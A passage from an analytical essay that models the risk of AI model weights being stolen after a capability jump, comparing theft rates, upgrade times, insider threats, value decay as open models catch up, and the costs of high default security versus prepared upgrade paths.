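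At r = 0.1 the average wait for a theft is ten months, and the same cut in upgrade time, from 12 months to six, lowers the risk by 25 percentage points. A developer therefore needs a rough estimate of r to judge whether a faster upgrade is worth paying for. If thieves need about a month, the developer has to upgrade within weeks to lower the risk much.

The developer can also lower the theft rate, r. The formula depends only on the product of r and the upgrade time, U, so an interim measure that halves r protects the weights as much as an upgrade that takes half as long.

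Time spent before the decision to upgrade also adds to the risk of theft. If a one-month upgrade follows three weeks of testing and discussion, the chance of theft at r = 0.1 is about 16% instead of 10%.

A constant rate is a simplification. An outside attacker may need weeks to prepare, which would make the first days safer than in the model, while an announcement could prompt a rush of attempts. Real upgrades are also installed in stages, so r should fall as each stage takes effect.

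### An intruder who is already inside

Some attackers may have access before the jump. If there is a 20% chance of this, and such an attacker copies the weights immediately, the chance of theft at r = 0.1 rises to 76% for a 12-month upgrade, 56% for six months and 28% for one month.

The one-month figure changes most, from 10% to 28%. No upgrade, however fast, could bring it below 20%, because only security in place before the jump helps against such an intruder.

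The 20% is a guess, but Dean's security forecast helps us judge it. Dean assumed that about 0.5% of employees with access to a leading American company's research secrets were passing them to a rival state, which is roughly his estimate of the share of spies in the Manhattan Project. If the same share applied to people who can copy weights, and each person's loyalty were independent, the chance of at least one spy would be 20% in a group of 45 and over 99% in a group of 1,000. Secrets are easier to pass on than weights, so the true chances may be lower. Even so, 20% looks low for a company where hundreds of researchers can reach the weights directly.

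### How quickly stolen weights lose value

A theft in month ten may do less damage than one in the first week, because rival models catch up in the meantime. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open models were four months behind the best closed ones. Anyone can download an open model's weights, so once an open model matches the stolen one, the thief gains little that isn't already free.

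To estimate the lag, Epoch AI combined many benchmarks into one score. For each day from January to late May, it took the best open model and found the last date on which no closed model was clearly better. The average lag rises to six months if the open model must score strictly higher than the closed one.

A four-month lag suggests that a model's value falls at a rate d of about 0.25 a month. The model then loses 22% of its remaining value each month and keeps 37% of its initial value after four months. The expected loss as a share of the initial value is r/(r + d) × (1 − e^(−(r + d)U)). The table gives the results at r = 0.1.

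| Upgrade latency | Expected loss | Expected loss with a 20% chance of an intruder inside |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 28% | 43% |
| 6 months | 25% | 40% |
| 1 month | 8% | 27% |

The first weeks after a capability jump matter most because the model weights are worth most then. If the upgrade never came, the expected loss would be only 29% of the weights' initial value. Nearly a third of that loss would occur in the first month and almost two thirds in the first three months. The last six months of a 12-month upgrade add only three percentage points to the expected loss.

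A developer should therefore prioritize the measures that take effect soonest. Suppose its upgrade takes the full 12 months, but after one month it introduces a measure that halves the theft rate. Its expected loss is 20%, compared with 25% if it finished the upgrade in six months without such a measure.

These results assume a four-month lag, which may be too short. Epoch AI acknowledges that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and that companies do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though some private tests may have used outside providers that ran the open models badly. With an eight-month lag, the expected losses are 41% for a 12-month upgrade, 33% for a six-month upgrade and 9% for a one-month upgrade. The one-month figure barely changes, but cutting the upgrade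 time from 12 months to six becomes more worthwhile.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a gap of four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) compared the open model GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 roughly matched a model released four months earlier, and on a long simulated attack it roughly matched one released almost seven months earlier. Epoch AI's later *Open-weight models* (October 2026) estimates the gap in hacking at six to seven months.

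### When the value would not fall

These lags describe ordinary progress, so they may not apply after a capability jump. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match the recent jumps of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If nobody else can reproduce an ability for two years, the stolen weights may keep most of their value throughout that time. In that case, the chances of theft without adjusting for decay (70%, 45% and 10%) are a better guide to the loss.

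When rivals catch up, that also protects the public only in some cases. A criminal gains little from stealing a model when an equally good one is free to download. But if those rivals keep their models on their own servers, the criminal still has no substitute. And if the danger is that one group could use the model to build a weapon, a free equivalent makes the theft less important without making anyone safer.

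A stolen model can also help the thief catch up. A state that used one to speed up its own research would keep the benefit after the stolen model was out of date, so the loss from an early theft could grow over time.

A model that finds software flaws becomes less useful to hackers once defenders have repaired the flaws it can find, and AISI describes the lag as a period in which defenders can prepare. But companies often take more than a month to fix a known flaw, so a thief who copied such a model in the first week could still use it against many of them.

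### Four options before a jump

The calculations so far assume a jump has happened, but the developer has to choose its default level of security before it knows whether one will. Suppose the chance of a jump is 10% and a theft after one would do 100 units of damage. For simplicity, this example ignores the possibilities that the weights lose value over time and that intruders are already inside.

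If the developer waits and then needs 12 months to upgrade, its expected loss at r = 0.1 is 10% × 70% × 100, or 7. If it needs only one month, the expected loss is 1. High security from the start is worth paying for if it costs less than 7, assuming it stops every theft. A pre-built upgrade path that takes one month to activate is worth paying for if it costs less than 6.

A pause burdens the developer only if there is a jump. It may leave copies of the weights in storage, as OpenAI's pause of Astra work did, so it lowers the theft rate without ending the risk. The developer could go further by deleting all copies of the weights except one, kept on a disconnected system until the upgrade is ready.

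To compare the options, suppose that high security from the start costs 10 and a pre-built path costs 3. Suppose also that the developer stops using the model immediately after a jump, which costs 5 a month, and needs a week to take the weights offline. These costs are invented, and the totals exclude the price of the 12-month upgrade.

| Option | Expected loss from theft | Expected cost of protection | Total |
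|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, then upgrade in 12 months | 7.0 | 0 | 7.0 |
| High security from the start | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Pre-built path, active in 1 month | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Weights offline during a 12-month upgrade | 0.2 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| Pre-built path, with weights offline for 1 month | 0.2 | 3.5 | 3.7 |

With these numbers, the cheapest choice is to prepare the upgrade in advance and take the weights offline while activating it. Being offline protects the weights until the upgrade works, and the preparation shortens the time they have to stay offline. An unprepared developer would have to go a year without its best model, and managers might reconnect it early.

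The advantage disappears if activation is slow. The SL5 Task Force aims for activation within six months, and a six-month delay brings the expected loss from theft to 4.5. The path's total cost is then 7.5, which is more than the cost of waiting. If the weights are also offline for those six months, the total is 6.2, the same as without any preparation. At this cost, the path needs either faster activation or an interim measure that costs less than taking the weights offline.

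Preparation may bring other benefits. *Implications of the AI security gap* (2025), by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research writing in a personal capacity, considers a scenario in which the US government lets only one company continue at the frontier. A company that could already work under very tight security would have a better chance of being chosen. The table omits this benefit because its value is hard to estimate.

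A developer can also apply high security selectively. Suppose it forecasts which third of its new models are most likely to jump unexpectedly in capability, and 80% of the jumps occur in that third. If it protects only those models from the start, the average cost of security falls from 10 to 3.3 and the expected loss from theft is 1.4. The total of 4.7 is lower than the total for either waiting or protecting every model. Anthropic did something similar when it chose ASL-3 for its next leading model and left the less capable Sonnet 4 at the lower level.

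### The case for a lower default

High security costs money and slows research. The Apollo researcher thinks many people in AI badly underestimate the slowdown. Under strict security, researchers wait for approval before they run an experiment or use a new tool. They can discuss their ideas with fewer colleagues and see fewer results from other teams. Some experiments become impossible because the data they produce might reveal too much about the weights.

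The researcher also expects safety research to suffer more than other work, because much of it consists of trying things on the most capable model available and seeing how it responds, so many people need broad access.

Slower research can also shrink a developer's lead. If high security made research 20% slower, a developer would make 9.6 months of its usual progress in a year. The missing 2.4 months are more than half of the four-month lead over open models that Epoch AI measured. The slowdown would affect every model the developer protected, including the nine in ten that never have a capability jump.

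The benefits of a high default are less certain than its drawbacks. RAND's experts disagreed about how much the most restrictive measures help, and assuming that high security stops every theft tilts the comparison towards a high default. Some measures could weaken security. At SL5, a company may have to replace popular outside software with its own tools, and the Apollo researcher points out that a new tool with few users is likely to contain more undiscovered flaws. RAND generally advises companies to make the controls at one level work well before they spend heavily on the next. A company that rushes towards SL5 could end up with expensive protections while still using weak passwords.

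Isolation can also defeat the purpose of the system. Schwartau calls a network with no outside connection "the perfect security" but adds that businesses have networks in order to communicate. A public AI service likewise needs outside connections to serve its users.

If one developer improves its security, its rivals may not follow. Suppose two developers have equally capable models, and each faces r = 0.1 during a 12-month upgrade. The chance that a thief gets at least one of the models is 91%. If one developer protects its model perfectly, the chance is still 70%. With a 10% chance of a jump, that developer's effort is worth about 2 to the public instead of 7, and the developer also falls behind its rival. This is a good argument for rules that apply to every leading developer, since most of the benefit comes only if both improve their security.

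The developer may not bear most of the loss. If 80 of the 100 units of damage fall on other people, waiting costs the company only 1.4, so it would lose money on a path that costs 3, even though the public would gain. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a hidden weakness for use in a war, which would not affect the company's peacetime profits.

The Apollo researcher lists the drawbacks for research in more detail than most supporters of a low default, but still calls them "a minimal price to pay" for a technology that could do extreme harm. The post also argues that security is worth improving even if it can't stop the strongest states. A state that steals a model has its own reasons to keep it from terrorists, so protection against weaker thieves still limits how far the weights spread. This would do little to reassure anyone who fears the state more than the terrorists.

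### Which values of r and U favour each side

The table uses the same 10% chance of a jump and the same loss of 100. It compares a 12-month upgrade with a pre-built path, excluding the cost of the path.

| Monthly theft rate (r) | Expected loss if the developer waits | Saved by a 1-month path | Saved by a 6-month path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 3.7 | Almost 0 |

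At r = 0.01, a low default is sensible unless protection is very cheap. At r = 0.1, a fast path provides most of the benefit of high security, so the developer should prefer it if high security would cost more than one extra unit. At r = 1, the expected loss with the fast path is still 6.3, so the developer needs either high security from the start or a way to take the weights offline within a day or two.

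The length of the upgrade matters just as much. If a developer lacks only stronger logins and tighter permissions, it might finish in a month without special preparation, and the chance of theft in that month is about 10% at r = 0.1 per month. If it lacks shielded buildings and secure chips, and needs three years to add them, the chance rises to 97%. A low default is therefore much easier to justify for measures that a developer can add quickly than for those that take years.

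The case for a high default level of security is stronger if an intruder may already be inside. A 20% chance of this raises the expected loss on the one-month path from 1 to 2.8. The case is weaker if the weights lose value over time, because the loss during a 12-month wait then drops from 7 to 2.8.

The public record gives only weak evidence about r. Dean's standard of a 95% chance of holding out for two months implies a rate of 0.026 per month for one matching attacker. Four such attackers working independently would raise the rate to 0.1, and about 40 would raise it to 1. The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 standard operations a year, so they could reach 0.1 with a small part of their capacity. A developer whose security was a level too low would face a higher rate from each attacker.

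However, the absence of known thefts is evidence for a lower rate. If three leading companies had each faced r = 0.1 for two years, the expected number of thefts would be about seven, and the chance of none would be less than one in a thousand. At r = 0.01, the chance of none would be about 49%. The true rate for past models was therefore probably far below 0.1, unless thefts went undetected or undisclosed.

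That record covers models that states may not have wanted badly enough to steal. A model with a sudden lead in hacking or research would attract more and better attackers. A rate of about 0.01 seems reasonable for an ordinary model at a well-defended company, and 0.1 or more for a model that several states have decided to steal. At those rates, a developer can keep a moderate default level of security for most models, but it should start early on the security measures that take longest to build, and protect the models most likely to have unexpected capability jumps from the first day of training.
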